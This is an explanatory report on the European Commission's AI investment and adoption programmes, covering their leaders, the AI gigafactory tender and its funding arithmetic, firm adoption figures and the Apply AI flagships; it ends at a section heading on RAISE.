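# Leaders of the European Commission's 2025 AI investment and adoption push

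## Who leads the Commission's AI push, and what can they decide?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes EU laws, runs spending programmes and enforces some of the rules. In 2025, under President Ursula von der Leyen, it launched four linked programmes to get more artificial intelligence (AI) built and used in Europe. InvestAI aims to mobilise €200 billion, most of it private, for AI investment. The AI Continent Action Plan covers computing power, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules. The Apply AI Strategy aims to speed up the use of AI in industry and the public sector. RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is a virtual institute that pools computing, data, talent and funding for researchers. Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, leads most of this work. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, leads the science part.

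None of the three can change the law or raise large new sums on her own authority. They mostly control what the Commission proposes, when it does so, and which existing funds back the proposals.

### From a priority to a law or a budget

The Commission has 27 members, one from each member state, who take decisions together as "the College". The European Parliament helps decide who they are. BTA's *European Parliament Greenlights Ekaterina Zaharieva for European Commissioner* reports that Parliament approved Zaharieva. The President gives each member a policy portfolio and sets out the tasks in a "mission letter".

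Von der Leyen signed the current letters on 17 September 2024. In her letter to Virkkunen (European Commission, 2024), she wrote that all members of the College were equal. She also wrote that Virkkunen would work under her guidance and report to her in a structured meeting every six months. Virkkunen's mission might change, she added, because she planned to review the whole structure of the College to fit the next long-term budget.

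Departments called directorates-general do the drafting. Virkkunen oversees the directorates-general for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) and for Digital Services. DG CONNECT houses the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI) and also supports AI development. Zaharieva oversees the research department, a taskforce on start-ups, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service.

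The Action Plan and the two strategies of October 2025 are "communications", statements of what the Commission intends to do. They bind nobody else and need no vote in Parliament. A proposal for a law, once the College adopts it, goes to Parliament and to the Council, where national ministers sit, and both can amend it or decline to pass it.

The long-term budget, the EU's seven-year spending plan, is even harder to change. The Commission proposed the next one in July 2025, and Euronews (2025) expected a gruelling fight over it between member states and Parliament. The current one runs until the end of 2027 and leaves little room for changes. Von der Leyen (2025) said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* that 90% of it was allocated from the start and less than 4% was flexible.

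### Ursula von der Leyen

Von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019 and began a second five-year term in December 2024. She was previously a German federal minister for fourteen years, first for family affairs, then labour, then defence.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe had come late to AI (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She said leadership was "still up for grabs" and Europe should concentrate on bringing AI into industry, where its companies have manufacturing data and know-how. She wanted shared computing sites modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and also promised to cut red tape.

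By late 2026 she was talking more about what Europe lacked. EU leaders held their first AI summit on 13 November. Afterwards she told reporters that Europe was missing large investment in chips, computing power and frontier AI, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU to mobilise billions of euro for AI Gigafactories, Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026). She said technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more, by the Commission's own estimates. She also said that Europe leads in AI adoption, with 37% of EU businesses using it in 2025. The Commission's figure for 2024 was 13.5%, and a near-tripling in one year more likely reflects a different survey than a sudden change in how firms work.

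In June 2026 von der Leyen appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, as an outside adviser. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes his job as purely advisory. He counsels her and Virkkunen and writes a report. He published a blueprint on 30 November, and its main demand, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), is European leadership in the industries where AI has the most potential. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), he gives Europe a year to a year and a half, a much tighter timetable than any in the Paris speech.

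### Henna Virkkunen

Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is a Finnish politician from the centre-right National Coalition Party. The European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* lists three ministerial posts between 2008 and 2014 (education, then public administration and local government, then transport and local government) and ten years in the European Parliament. Agence Europe's *Finland’s Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* compares her role to the digital portfolios that Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton held in the previous term.

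Von der Leyen asked her to secure supercomputer time for AI start-ups within 100 days through the AI factories, which are publicly funded centres built around EU supercomputers. She was also to write the Apply AI Strategy, help set up a European AI research council (which became RAISE) and draft a Cloud and AI Development Act. She is responsible for putting the EU's digital rulebook into effect, including the AI Act, so she both promotes the technology and oversees its regulation. Her portfolio also covers border management, organised crime, disinformation, cybersecurity, online shopping platforms and media policy.

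Virkkunen has repeatedly spoken in public about dependence on foreign suppliers. "We are willing to buy, but we need our own capacities," she told reporters in April 2025, as quoted by Kroet in *EU Commission presents plans to boost AI uptake, protect critical sectors*. Six months later, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she announced an "AI-first policy", under which companies and public bodies should always consider an AI solution when they make strategic decisions. She also encouraged public buyers to choose European products.

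Virkkunen gave the fullest account of her thinking in June 2026, when she and Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, presented proposals on chips, cloud computing, open-source software and energy (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen on the tech sovereignty package*). She said Europe relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. She defined sovereignty as being able to choose and to avoid dependence on a single dominant supplier, and denied that this amounts to protectionism. She also said taxpayers "cannot foot this bill alone".

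### Ekaterina Zaharieva

Zaharieva, from Bulgaria, is Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation. She began as a lawyer and later headed the Bulgarian president's office. She then served as justice minister from 2015 to 2017 and as foreign minister and deputy prime minister from 2017 to 2021, according to the European Commission's *Ekaterina Zaharieva*, which lists no research posts.

In her mission letter to Zaharieva (European Commission, 2024), von der Leyen asked for a strategy to get more European scientists using AI and for help in setting up the AI research council. Virkkunen's letter also includes the second task, so she and Zaharieva share it. Zaharieva generally works under the Executive Vice-President for Prosperity and Industrial Strategy, but under Virkkunen on questions of tech sovereignty. She also oversees how Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, allocates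 its funding, which counts for a lot in Brussels.

Zaharieva's stated views are more about research and young companies than about AI. In written answers to Parliament before taking office, she praised the 2024 competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, as an agenda for reforming EU research policy. In May 2025 she told Parliament that Europe must become "the best place on the globe to conduct research", according to BTA's *EU Commissioner Zaharieva Tells EP that Europe Must Become Global Research Powerhouse* (2025). By October 2026 her priorities were simpler regulation and funding for growing companies, and The Irish Times' *EU innovation chief optimistic on Europe’s ability to play central role* (2026) described her as hopeful about Europe's place in AI.

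### Who holds which lever

| Lever | Who operates it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| EU grants | The Commission; Zaharieva oversees Horizon Europe | Parliament and member states, which fix the size of each programme |
| Loans, guarantees and equity | Largely the European Investment Bank Group, the EU's public bank, with some cover from the EU budget | The member states, which own the bank |
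| National money | Each government | The Commission, which polices state aid |
| Supercomputers and the tender for gigafactories | EuroHPC, the joint body of the EU and participating states | The participating states, through its governing board |
| Law | The Commission proposes | Parliament and the Council, which pass, amend or reject |
| Private investment | Companies and their investors | Nobody in Brussels, except by sharing the risk |

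The last row matters most for InvestAI, since companies and investors pledged €150 billion of its €200 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explains that the Commission's first contribution came from existing programmes. Member states could add money from their regional funds. Von der Leyen had no power to order anyone to pay the total she announced.

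### The launches of 2025

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris on 11 February 2025. On 9 April the Commission adopted the Action Plan and invited companies to express interest in building AI gigafactories, planned industry-led computing sites several times larger than an AI factory. It also opened public consultations on the Apply AI Strategy and on the cloud law.

The Apply AI Strategy and its companion, the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), followed on 8 October. The science strategy laid the groundwork for RAISE, and Virkkunen and Zaharieva launched the RAISE pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November (*Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025).

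The strategies were about a week behind the Action Plan's schedule, and the RAISE pilot was early. The Cloud and AI Development Act was due by March 2026, but Virkkunen presented it in June. It was a proposal that Parliament and the Council still had to approve.

### The Action Plan's five pillars

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) has five parts, each with a list of dated actions.

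1. Computing infrastructure. The Commission and EuroHPC planned nine new AI-optimised supercomputers and an upgrade to a tenth machine, enough to more than triple EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI. They had chosen 13 AI factories by April 2025, and the European Commission later raised the number to at least 19.
2. Data. "Data Labs" inside the AI factories are to bring together data from factories that work in the same sector, such as health or energy. They can also clean the data and help companies pool theirs without breaking competition law.
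3. Adoption. The EU already had a network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, advice centres where smaller firms can test a technology before paying for it. From December 2025 the hubs were to concentrate on AI. One of them had helped Gas Grün, a small German biogas company, to develop an AI control system for its plants.
4. Skills. An AI Skills Academy is to run a pilot degree in generative AI, apprenticeships with industry, fellowships to attract researchers from abroad, and schemes for women returning to work after a career break.
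5. Simpler compliance. A Service Desk in the AI Office answers companies' questions about the AI Act and offers tools such as decision trees, so that a small firm can work out which duties apply to it.

The Commission can start most of these with grants and staff it already has. Slow permitting is a harder obstacle. The Commission estimated in the plan that permits for a European data centre often take more than 48 months, which is more than twice the time Snabe now thinks Europe has. Faster permits are one aim of the cloud law, which needs approval from Parliament and the Council.

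### The dispute over "human reasoning"

Von der Leyen made her most contested statement about AI in her budget speech of 20 May 2025. Arguing for a more flexible budget, she gave AI as an example of a change nobody had planned for. She said that when negotiators settled the current budget, AI had seemed likely to "approach human reasoning" around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

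She had been more careful in Paris, where she said that "some" expected such models within a year. In the Action Plan, which came between the two statements, the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, "matching human capabilities".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out what von der Leyen's remark was based on. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that it was based on statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 10 November 2025 the group published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. The letter had 73 signatories that day (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*,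 2025) and more than 200 a week later.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two critics behind the campaign, argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the problem went beyond one speech. They cited the Action Plan's passage on general intelligence and the "AI-first" line in Apply AI as examples of executives' speculation becoming policy. They wrote that the public would bear the burden, for instance through the plan to triple data-centre capacity. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024.

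The Commission did not withdraw the remark, but it defended a narrower claim. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only observing that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that planning should stay flexible. In May, a commenter on *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* (2025) had similarly read the speech as a general shift towards shorter timelines. That is a fair reading of her argument, though her words "we expect" made a stronger claim.

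By "next year" von der Leyen meant 2026, and as of December 2026 her forecast has held up well. The strongest AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still uneven and are weaker at judging which questions and findings matter. But von der Leyen said "approach", and they have done that in any ordinary sense of the word. The scientists were wrong to treat the claim as baseless. They had a better case against its sourcing, because a Commission with its own scientific service should not have had to rely on three men who sell AI models and the chips that run them for a budget forecast, even if they turned out to be right.

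## How is the gigafactory money meant to work, and what has it produced?

InvestAI's €200 billion is a target for total investment, and very little of it is public money. By December 2026 the EU had firmly set aside €1 billion for gigafactories, and it will pay that money only once the sites are running. No consortium had yet won a contract.

### What the €200 billion consisted of

The €150 billion in private pledges came from a group called the EU AI Champions Initiative, and von der Leyen said Europe would add €50 billion. The pledges are investors' own plans for spending on AI in Europe, and the money is not pooled in a shared fund. Of the combined €200 billion, she earmarked €20 billion for a European fund to build gigafactories.

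The top-up was not new public money either. The Commission's first contribution came from existing programmes: Digital Europe, which pays for computing and digital skills, Horizon Europe, and InvestEU, which guarantees loans and investments. If the EU guarantees part of a loan, the Commission can count the whole loan as "mobilised", so the headline figure is larger than the public cost.

The €20 billion figure was the size of the fund in 2025, but in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), "more than €20 billion" is the private investment that public money is meant to attract. Public bodies will buy computing time through the tender, which involves no investment fund.

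### From four sites to seven

The Commission first planned four gigafactories, then up to five in the Action Plan. Its invitation to express interest drew 76 replies by June 2025. In her State of the Union speech that September, von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming", as quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). But expressing interest costs a company almost nothing and doesn't commit it to anything.

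In December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank on financing the gigafactories. Regulation 2026/150 provided the legal basis in January 2026, extending EuroHPC's mandate from supercomputers and AI factories to gigafactories. It limits the EU's purchases to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure and requires participating states to at least match them. The press reported delays and withdrawals in June 2026, and EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July for up to seven sites in at least seven member states.

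Most of the planned sites got smaller as their number grew. In 2025 the Commission described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. Four of the seven sites now need only 75,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit EuroHPC uses that is named after a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. One newer chip counts as more than one H100, so a site can reach 75,000 with far fewer actual chips. Seven smaller sites are probably easier to agree on than four large ones, because more governments get one.

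### How the tender works

There are two lots, one for four medium-sized gigafactories and one for three large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out the procedure.

1. Governments pledge money to buy computing time from a site on their territory. Several can share the cost of one site.
2. Companies form a consortium or a joint company. A company under EU control must lead it, and the site must be in the EU. Other partners can come from a list of countries that includes the United States, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, but not China.
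3. EuroHPC ranks the bids on technical quality, expected impact, finances, number of chips and price. It offers contracts from the top of the list down, as far as the budget goes.
4. The winners build at their own expense. They have at most 18 months from signature to get the first phase running and through a technical audit.
5. Public payments then begin. The EU and the states pay for computing time over five years, at prices agreed in advance.
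6. If the next long-term budget provides the money, public bodies order more, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

In Lot 1, half of the computing time the buyers purchase comes with managed tools for building models, and the other half comes as ready-to-use AI services for public administrations and small firms. In Lot 2, the split is 60 to 40.

| | Lot 1: four medium sites | Lot 2: three large sites |
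|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips in phase 1 (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

EuroHPC JU had shown companies the same chip minimums and EU funding amounts six weeks earlier, in slides it marked as preliminary (*AI Gigafactories Info session*, 2026). In its launch coverage, ChinaTechNews reported that every site was planned to have at least 100,000 chips (*EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026), but that figure applies only to Lot 2 after expansion.

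The most powerful AI factory today, built around the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. A medium gigafactory would be about the same size in its first phase. The seven gigafactories together would start with at least 220,000 H100 equivalents and grow to at least 600,000.

### The sum behind the €30 billion

The EU's maximum contribution follows from the amounts per site:

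- Lot 1: 4 × (€100 million + €400 million) = €2 billion
- Lot 2: 3 × (€200 million + €800 million) = €3 billion

The EU's share comes to €5 billion, and matching money from the states brings the public total to €10 billion. If €5 billion is 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, the whole cost is about €29 billion, close to the €30 billion in the headlines. It also fits EuroHPC JU's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site, or €28–35 billion for seven.

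Only the €1 billion for phase 1 (4 × €100 million plus 3 × €200 million) is firm, and it is not new money because it comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion would be new, but it depends on a 2028–2034 budget that member states and Parliament have not agreed, and on a successor to EuroHPC. At the launch, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) also contrasted about €1 billion of committed money with the €30 billion headline figure.

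The EU may not spend even the full €5 billion. To receive the maximum €500 million, a Lot 1 consortium would have to spend €2.9 billion on chips, storage, networks, cooling and software. For a site of the minimum size, 75,000 H100 equivalents, that is about €39,000 each. The Lot 2 figure is about €59,000. Each new generation of chips delivers more computing per euro, so a minimum-size site will probably cost less, which would reduce the EU's payment because it is limited to 17% of that spending. Consortia could still receive the maximum by building sites well above the minimum size, which EuroHPC allows.

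The consortia have to raise the full cost before they receive any public payment, and they also pay for buildings, electricity and staff. The €10 billion of public money therefore doesn't fund construction alongside the €20 billion of private money. It reaches the consortia later, as income from a customer. This protects taxpayers well, since they pay nothing for a site that never opens, but it gives bidders much less help with the hardest part, which is raising several billion euros at the start.

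### Moving deadlines

EuroHPC first set a closing date of 12 November 2026. On 22 October, a Spanish business site reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December after the call had received no bids (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies rarely submit bids this large early.

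In a second delay, on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 and left Lot 2 at 3 December. It explained in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that governments needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money. This is plausible, because the list of national pledges was still blank in the specifications of 28 July. A consortium cannot get the EU's share unless a government matches it. In June EuroHPC planned to make the pledges binding six weeks before closing. If it keeps to that, the Lot 1 governments have until 24 December.

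Lot 2 closed on 3 December. Two days later, neither EuroHPC nor the press appeared to have reported how many bids had come in.

EuroHPC originally expected to choose the winners in early 2027. With 18 months for construction, the first sites would open in the second half of 2028, after Snabe's window for catching up has closed. The Lot 1 sites would probably open later.

The construction period is also far shorter than the usual wait for data-centre permits, and the Cloud and AI Development Act will not shorten that wait in time for the first winners. They will therefore need to have land, permits and a grid connection largely secured when they sign.

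### Who is bidding

Spain's bid is the best documented. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists its members as the state technology company SETT, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. The site is in Móra la Nova, Tarragona province. In November the Catalan government released more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land there, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

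The Spanish government approved €719 million for the project in June and holds 47.99% of the bidding company, according to *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026), a post on the blog TIC's en la Web that takes the shareholdings from El País. So the state would be both a customer of the gigafactory and the owner of almost half of it. If other governments do the same, a large part of the "private" €20 billion will also come from taxpayers.

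Spain's pledge to buy computing time is smaller. Spain and Portugal committed €200 million for phase 1, and Spain another €50 million for phase 2, but they had reached no agreement on the project by late October (Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026)). Even in the smaller lot, the EU offers up to €400 million per site for phase 2, and governments must match what it pays. The rules allow Spain to raise its pledge, but it would have to increase it several times over to get the full amount.

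It is unclear which lot Spain is in. Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la gigafactoría de IA* (2026) placed it in Lot 1 in September. Segre later gave the due date as 3 December, the Lot 2 deadline, and the €200 million would also fit Lot 2. Spain may have switched lots, or Segre may have used the old date.

The network company Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the energy-storage company Skeleton and the computing providers Verda and Nscale announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, as German contenders. Polarise, a cloud company from Düsseldorf, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium (Polarise, 2026).

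### What exists already

The Commission has achieved more with the smaller AI factories than with the gigafactories. There are 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with 13 associated "antennas", and EuroHPC JU puts the investment at €2.6 billion. JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)).

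Europe is still ordering publicly funded supercomputers. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland with funding from EuroHPC and six countries. Public bodies own or co-own these machines and pay for them directly, which makes them simpler to deliver than a gigafactory that has to support itself commercially.

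### Will anyone use them?

The most specific criticism comes from Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, a potential bidder. He said in November that he was somewhat disappointed with the tender (Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*). Operators had expected public bodies to take up 30 to 35% of a site, he said, but that share applies only to the computing part, and the real figure would be 10 to 15% at most. He said his investors could not finance the project on those terms. Telekom had not decided to invest.

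A rough calculation supports him for the first phase. Public bodies would spend up to €200 million on a Lot 1 site over five years, or €40 million a year. If 25,000 chips run all year at an assumed price of €2 an hour each, the computing time is worth about €440 million. The public purchase would cover 9% of that, compared with 11% for Lot 2. If the phase 2 money arrives in full and public bodies spread it over five years, the shares rise to about 15% for Lot 1 and 23% for Lot 2, so his maximum is too low for a large site at full size.

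Höttges also said operators must keep 60% of capacity free for the public sector, and that the idle machines would be very costly. The only similar figure in the main specifications is the 60/40 split of services in Lot 2, which applies only to the time that public bodies buy. He may have misread that figure or been referring to a clause in the draft contract.

The Commission says public bodies are only meant to be the first reliable customer, and industry should find the rest. Telekom's experience suggests this is possible. Its AI data centre in Munich, which opened in February 2026 at a cost of about €1 billion, has sold out, with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is doubling the number of chips there, but the site will then still draw only 20 megawatts, a sixth of what the smallest full-size gigafactory needs. There is real demand for AI computing in Europe, but potential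 lenders are right to press the question of whether seven consortia can each sell a gigafactory's worth at prices that repay several billion euros, which is much less clear.

### American chips and American customers

Virkkunen called the computing power of gigafactories "a strategic necessity for Europe" at the launch, but their main component, the AI chips, will almost certainly be American. EuroHPC measures every bid against an Nvidia chip and rewards the most advanced hardware. It only encourages bidders to consider European chips in phase 2, if they judge the chips mature enough. LUMI-AI, which a French company is building, also uses American chips, from AMD.

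EuroHPC defines sovereignty as control over the site. The operator must be in the EU, its staff must run the critical systems from EU territory, and the core data must stay under the law of a member state. Bidders should also have a European software stack working within four years of opening. Putting control of the site ahead of European chips is sensible, since no European company makes a competitive chip for training large models, and requiring one would have meant no gigafactories. But Europe will still depend on US export policy whenever it wants to expand a gigafactory or replace its chips.

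The rules on customers are harder to defend. EuroHPC JU lets consortia sign up large cloud companies, including American ones, as "anchor customers", which can run their own services on their part of the site outside the sovereignty and data-location rules. US law can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, which is the risk the rules are supposed to remove. User screening still covers the entire site, and a public body made up of the Commission and the funding governments must approve access for any foreign user that raises security concerns.

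EuroHPC justifies the exception by saying early income is needed, and it asks bidders for a plan, with dates, for bringing in more European customers. The public sector will buy so little that some sites may not get built without the exception. The think tank Open Future calls the sovereignty case a shaky bet, and its criticism is fair on this point. A European-owned building full of American chips, rented mostly to American cloud companies, would meet many of the formal requirements but do little for Europe's independence.

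### Are they big enough?

American companies are building on a much larger scale. Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion. They planned about 1,200 megawatts for its first site, in Texas, which is eight times the minimum for a large gigafactory. All seven gigafactories together would need 930 megawatts at their minimum size.

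EuroHPC sets no upper limit on the size of a gigafactory, but a consortium that builds a larger one still gets no more than the maximum funding for its lot. The Commission leaves private investors to pay the rest, in line with Virkkunen's view that taxpayers cannot pay for everything.

A large gigafactory would still be useful for building advanced models. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 operations in a month, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A single team using the whole site could therefore train a very large model in a few weeks, but the contracts do not guarantee that access. For exceptionally heavy public workloads, the operator only has to make its best efforts to free up an undivided block of machines, and it will have paying customers on the others.

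## What do Apply AI and RAISE do for firms and laboratories?

The gigafactories will need customers, and the Commission has two programmes that could help create them. The Apply AI Strategy is for companies and public bodies that make little use of AI, while RAISE is for researchers who lack the computing power, data or training to use it. Both mostly direct money from existing EU funds into new projects, and their visible results by late 2026 were networks, calls for proposals and events.

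### How many firms use AI

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) starts from 2024 figures by Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, which show that only 13.5% of EU businesses, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, used AI. In 2025 the share reached 20% of firms with at least ten employees, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, with Denmark highest at 42% and Romania lowest at 5.2%. The strategy did not cause the rise, since the Commission adopted it only two months before Eurostat published the new figure.

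Large firms are far ahead of small ones in using AI. In 2024, 41% of EU firms with 250 or more employees used it, according to Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*. The gap was still wide in Germany in 2025, when 23% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 57% of the largest firms, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026).

Other surveys found much higher numbers. In a Eurobarometer poll from October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers plan work or judge performance. Most of those firms described their use as limited and experimental (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026)). A December survey found that most EU firms now use generative AI, but only 21% of those users see benefits so far (Euronews'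 *AI benefits for businesses* (2026)).

Some of the difference comes from growth since 2025, and some from looser definitions, which probably also explain von der Leyen's figure of 37% for 2025. Many European firms have now tried AI, but few rely on it.

### What the strategy contains

The Commission chose at least one flagship project for each of ten industrial sectors and for the public sector, after a public consultation and 17 meetings with people from those sectors. The table gives one flagship for each sector, with its target date from the annex to the strategy.

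| Sector | Example of a flagship | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and medicines | Network of AI screening centres | Mid-2027 |
| Robotics | "Catalyst" that brings robot makers and users together | From late 2025 |
| Manufacturing and construction | Advanced AI models and agents for factories | Late 2026 |
| Defence, security and space | Highly secure computing sites | Late 2026 |
| Transport and cars | Cities that try out self-driving services | Late 2026 |
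| Telecoms | Shared AI platform for network operators | Late 2026 |
| Energy | AI models for forecasting and grid balancing | From early 2026 |
| Climate and environment | Open-source model of the Earth system | From late 2025 |
| Farming and food | Platform for specialised farming tools | Early 2027 |
| Culture and media | Small studios for virtual film production | Early 2027 |
| Public sector | Toolbox of reusable open-source AI tools | Mid-2026 |

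Most entries in the full list begin with a verb such as "launch", "fund", "support" or "foster". The Commission can therefore meet many of its deadlines by opening a call for proposals, whether or not anyone uses the result.

Small firms get most of their help from the European Digital Innovation Hubs, the advice centres that the Commission has refocused on AI. More than 250 hubs cover over 85% of EU regions. The Commission wrote that many small firms find AI too complicated or too expensive, and that they need impartial advice. It also wants the hubs to promote European products, and planned to invite European companies to offer their models through them. That conflicts with impartial advice, because an adviser will sometimes have to recommend an American tool, especially if Europe lacks frontier AI, as von der Leyen says.

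The Commission planned competitions under a Frontier AI Initiative to build advanced European models. Winners get free computing time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, and their models are to be open to public bodies, scientists and businesses.

Two bodies are meant to guide the strategy. The Apply AI Alliance is a forum, largely online, where companies, researchers and campaign groups can tell officials what is holding AI back in their sector. The AI Observatory, which the Commission scheduled for mid-2026, is to measure the effects of AI on each sector and on jobs. The Commission intends to use its findings to propose a target for public and private AI investment.

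Virkkunen hosted the first Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake* announced nearly 1,000 participants, another 2,500 online and an award for three start-ups.

### "AI first" and "buy European"

Virkkunen's "AI-first policy" advises organisations to always consider AI, but it is not binding. The Commission has tried to set an example by giving all staff its own generative AI tool, GPT@EC.

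Dignum (2026), in *Apply AI*, argues that an organisation should first ask what it wants to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is the right means, rather than start from a default in favour of AI. She accepts that the Commission mentions risks, but says such a default puts the burden of proof on people who have doubts.

She is right about decisions that affect people's rights, such as who receives a benefit, because mistakes there can do serious harm. Her argument is weaker for a small manufacturer. AI tools have improved so quickly that a firm that found nothing useful two years ago should look again, since doing so takes little effort.

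"Buy European" is aimed mainly at public bodies, with a preference for open-source software (the European Commission's page on the strategy). techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, asked for clarity on what the phrase means for suppliers outside the EU (*European Commission unveils AI strategies*). This matters because British researchers take part in Horizon Europe and can benefit from the science programme, while the purchasing preference may put British companies at a disadvantage.

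### Where the €1 billion comes from

The Commission said it was mobilising about €1 billion for Apply AI. The money comes mainly from four existing programmes: Horizon Europe, Digital Europe, EU4Health, and Creative Europe, which supports culture and media. Member states and Parliament had already agreed these budgets, so Apply AI redirects some of the money without adding to it.

The charge of relabelling is therefore fair, but the Commission had few other options because its long-term budget was almost fully allocated. It also expects the grants to have "important leverage effects", meaning that companies and governments will add their own money.

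The sum is small for the task. An equal split would give each of the eleven sectors about €90 million. Manufacturing has 2.2 million firms, so its share would be about €41 per firm. The Commission can pay for demonstrations with this money, but most firms will have to pay for AI themselves.

### One flagship: the screening centres

The Commission announced the screening centres in October 2025. They are meant to detect cancer and heart disease earlier, particularly in areas with few specialists, and to test AI tools in real clinics so that other hospitals know which ones work.

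The "centres" are existing hospitals that join a network. The European Commission's *Join the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026), published in February, invited healthcare organisations already using or preparing to use AI to express interest by 10 April. The members held their second meeting online on 28 October, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*. In December, Barna News' *Vall d'Hebron joins European AI screening network* (2026) reported that a large Barcelona hospital campus had joined and signed a manifesto calling for clinical testing of AI tools.

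A separate call, which closed on 1 October 2026, funds pilots. In these, AI will flag findings on X-rays, MRI scans and other images, and a medical professional will review them (European Commission's *Large-Scale Pilots of AI and GenAI for Medical Imaging*). The EU will pay €9 million, half the cost of two projects of about three years each, and the participants must pay the other half (European Commission's *Info day digital health topics under Digital Europe Programme*).

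EU4Health is also funding a new project on health data and AI in heart care (Healthcare in Europe, *European initiative to accelerate AI uptake in cardiovascular care*, 2026).

The Commission should easily meet its mid-2027 target because the network already exists. But the imaging pilots will probably run from 2027 to 2030. Hospitals that want evidence from them before buying anything will have a long wait, and the tools being tested will be several generations old by then.

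### From an AI research council to RAISE

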